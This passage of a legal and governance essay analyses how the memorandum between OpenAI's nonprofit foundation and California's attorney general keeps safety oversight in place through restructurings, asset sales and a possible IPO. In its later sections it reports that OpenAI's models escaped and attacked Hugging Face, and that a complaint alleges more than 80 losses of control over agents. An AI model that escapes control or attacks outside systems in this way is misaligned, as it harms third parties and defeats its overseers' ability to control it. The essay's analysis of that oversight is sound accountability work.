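OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, must require directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. This duty extends to decisions of the committee "or any successor committee", so the foundation could not end it by renaming the committee. But the memorandum uses that phrase only once, and its paragraphs on the approval right and the power to halt releases mention only the existing committee. A court would probably apply those paragraphs to a replacement committee, though repeating the phrase would have removed the doubt.

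OpenAI Group also needs the foundation's written approval for "any sale of material assets". This threshold is lower than the "all or substantially all" in a bond contract, so selling a single frontier model might need approval.

The same paragraph protects the foundation's Class N shares, which carry the power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The company may not change its certificate or bylaws, "including by way of merger or otherwise", in a way that disproportionately harms those shares. The reference to mergers matters in Delaware. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the state's Supreme Court gave preferred shareholders a vote on a merger that would have eliminated their rights, because their company's certificate covered changes made by merger. An earlier court had refused such a vote in a case where the certificate did not mention mergers.

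### Where the text stops

The foundation keeps these powers only while it holds the Class N shares, and the memorandum lets the foundation's board decide whether to give up those shares. Nine of the board's eleven members also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Most of the people who could surrender control of the company therefore also run it, although they owe duties to the mission and an attorney general could sue them for neglecting it.

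The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a reduction of the Class N rights. The notice does not count until it is complete, and he can hire experts at the foundation's expense, so he would have some time to prepare a lawsuit. He has no veto, so he would need to persuade a judge to stop the deal. By contrast, the owners of the Indian Point nuclear plant could not transfer their licences until the nuclear regulator had agreed.

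The notice list doesn't include sales of material assets, so the foundation could approve a sale of model weights without telling the attorney general, unless the sale also amounted to a change of control. He must receive "advance notice" of any material change to the safety committee's authority, but the memorandum does not specify how many days.

The memorandum applies only to its two parties, the foundation and the attorney general. Several of its promises are about what OpenAI Group will do, such as publishing an annual report on its progress towards the mission. OpenAI Group didn't sign, so if it broke one of these promises, the attorney general would probably have to sue the foundation for failing to make it comply. A lawyer from OpenAI OpCo, the company responsible for OpenAI's framework under SB 53, signed on the foundation's behalf.

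The text has no successors-and-assigns clause, no definition of an affiliate and no general anti-avoidance rule. The first omission matters least, since *Regal Knitwear* shows how little those words can do to an outsider. A more serious gap is that the foundation never promises to make a buyer accept the terms. One sentence, using the memorandum's own names for the foundation and its promises, would help:

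> The NFP will not approve a transfer of model weights, or give up its Class N shares, until the recipient has agreed in writing with the Attorney General to follow the Representations.

The memorandum is still much stronger than a published policy in two respects. It names the San Francisco Superior Court as the place to settle disputes, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent, whereas OpenAI can rewrite its safety policies alone. However, a future attorney general could agree to end the memorandum, and it sets no penalty for a breach.

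### Whether OpenAI Group stays a subsidiary

The memorandum defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit "together with its subsidiaries" but does not define "subsidiary." Some promises apply to "OpenAI" as a whole, so which entities they cover depends on that term. For example, "OpenAI" must reduce risks to teenagers and give the attorney general timely information about its operations.

The parties can hardly have meant "subsidiary" to require majority ownership, because the foundation owned only 26% of OpenAI Group's equity on its first day and the memorandum's opening lines describe the nonprofit as keeping control. Under a control test, OpenAI Group remains a subsidiary as long as the foundation can appoint its board, even if new share issues cut the foundation's stake to 10%. It would probably stop being one if the foundation gave up its Class N shares.

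A smaller stake would weaken the foundation in another way. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) notes that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in twelve months. If every share had one vote and the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to pass it. If the foundation held only 10%, they would need about 74%. The foundation would still choose the replacements, but a director who wanted to delay a profitable model would have more reason to fear removal by shareholders.

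### The seven restructurings

Suppose Alder had signed the same memorandum. A nonprofit, the Alder Foundation, appoints Alder's board through special shares. Its safety committee has forbidden Alder to release its new model until the outside evaluator confirms the safeguards.

| Restructuring | What the text provides | Does the testing rule reach the recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Share sale | The foundation still appoints the board, and the committee can still halt the release | Alder must still follow it, unless the foundation gives up its special shares |
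| 2. Sale of weights to Birch | The foundation must approve if the weights are "material assets" | No |
| 3. Sister company or 49% venture | The committee oversees any company the foundation controls | Yes for a sister company under the foundation; for the venture, only if Alder controls it |
| 4. Team hire and licence | Perhaps nothing, because a non-exclusive licence may not be a "sale" | No |
| 5. Cloud partner | The committee can set conditions before Alder hands over the model | Only through Alder's contract with the partner |
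| 6. Series of small transfers | The foundation must approve any sale that is material by itself | No |
| 7. Insolvency sale | No specific term | No |

The text works best for the share sale, where Alder's published policy was weakest. A new owner could buy all the ordinary shares and still not be able to choose the board that decides whether to keep the testing rule.

The foundation can refuse the sale to Birch or require a testing agreement first. If it approves the sale without one, Birch takes on no obligation. The safety committee might also object that handing over an untested model is an action "relating to safety and security" and so needs its approval. The same argument could cover the licence to the rival, but the contract is not public, so no one outside OpenAI knows how far the real committee's approval right extends.

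Microsoft's position resembles the licensing and outsourcing cases. According to Transformer, the deal announced alongside the restructuring extended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models through 2032. The memorandum puts no duties on Microsoft. OpenAI's safety committee could stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but the contract between the two companies would determine whether Microsoft could still use a copy it already had.

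The small transfers could escape approval because the memorandum measures each sale against the assets of the whole group and does not mention a series of sales. The attorney general would have a better reply than the lenders had in the Liberty Media case, because the foundation's directors owe a continuing duty to the mission. He could argue that they should have considered the combined effect of the transfers.

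In an insolvency, a bankruptcy court could approve a sale of the weights over the foundation's objection, because creditors' claims rank ahead of owners'. The Bankruptcy Code's protection for nonprofits' property would not apply, because the weights belong to a for-profit company.

### The first year

The safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. He added that its requests for more information had delayed other models and that nobody had resisted. His testimony is the best evidence that the agreements preserved a working check, although Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee acted.

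The coalition's assessment in September 2026 covered each commitment in turn. It found most of them met, or presumed so because the relevant contracts and meetings are private, and rated three "potentially noncompliant":

- the duty to consider only the mission on safety
- the duty to give the foundation the staff and resources it needs
- the requirement for a majority of independent directors

On the first point, the coalition relies mainly on the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The incident shows serious failures in testing and monitoring, but not that directors put profit first. The coalition says it does not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes.

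The coalition's point about staff is more persuasive. It found no public evidence that anyone helps the committee full-time, and the committee's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to provide whatever support the foundation reasonably needs, and lets the foundation's board decide any disagreement. If the foundation never asks for safety staff, OpenAI Group may comply fully while the committee remains too weak to do its job.

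Independence is harder to judge because the memorandum lets OpenAI Group's own board decide which outside interests could compromise a director. The coalition objects that several directors run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI or have other interests in the industry.

The foundation had a year to add a second director, besides Kolter, who serves only on its own board. That deadline was still open in the assessment but has since passed. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published on the first anniversary, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September met this term about six weeks early. It credits OpenAI only with doing the minimum, since nine of the eleven directors serve on both boards.

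The *Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. Such a change would not necessarily breach the memorandum, which refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not to wording OpenAI uses elsewhere. Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring.

OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress at least once a year. The coalition had found none by September 2026, and no news outlet seems to have covered one by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. The memorandum gives no exact due date and little detail about the contents, so a short and flattering report could satisfy it.

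OpenAI has called its structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today", according to Transformer. OpenAI's *Our structure* adds that the foundation's board took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously. The foundation also has a warrant entitling it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold. OpenAI says this ties the money available for charity to the company's success. The coalition worries that the warrant rewards speed, because it understands that the increase must happen within 15 years. OpenAI's page says "after 15 years", which would give the foundation less reason to hurry.

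### Selling shares to the public

In June, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares on a stock market. In October, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (Reuters, 2026) described the company as still preparing for the offering.

An offering would not by itself end the foundation's control. OpenAI Group generally needs the foundation's approval to create new shares that vote in board elections, although the memorandum makes an exception for certain shares issued in acquisitions. But underwriters or large investors might ask the foundation to give up some of its Class N rights to raise the price, and the foundation could agree after giving the 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers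 and the committee's contractual rights will survive.

A listing could also make the promises easier to check. Listed companies must generally file their important contracts, which would probably include the one that gives the committee its approval right. Investors could sue if the company misdescribed that right, though only for their own losses.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. He had opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page. Because these laws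 apply to anyone, Bonta could sue OpenAI Group directly even though it never signed the memorandum. He could also sue a buyer that ran equally dangerous tests.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents. The memorandum already entitles the attorney general to quarterly meetings with OpenAI Group's senior staff and to timely information about operations. If the allegation is right, neither those terms nor subpoenas got him all the incident details he wanted.

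OpenAI disputes this account. According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026), its spokesperson said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had strengthened its safeguards, and had worked constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

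Bonta wants a court order changing how OpenAI operates. Such an order would bind OpenAI Group itself, and violating it could be contempt of court. If the two sides settle, he could also ask for a promise not to hand over models until the recipient has accepted the same safety duties, a term the memorandum lacks.
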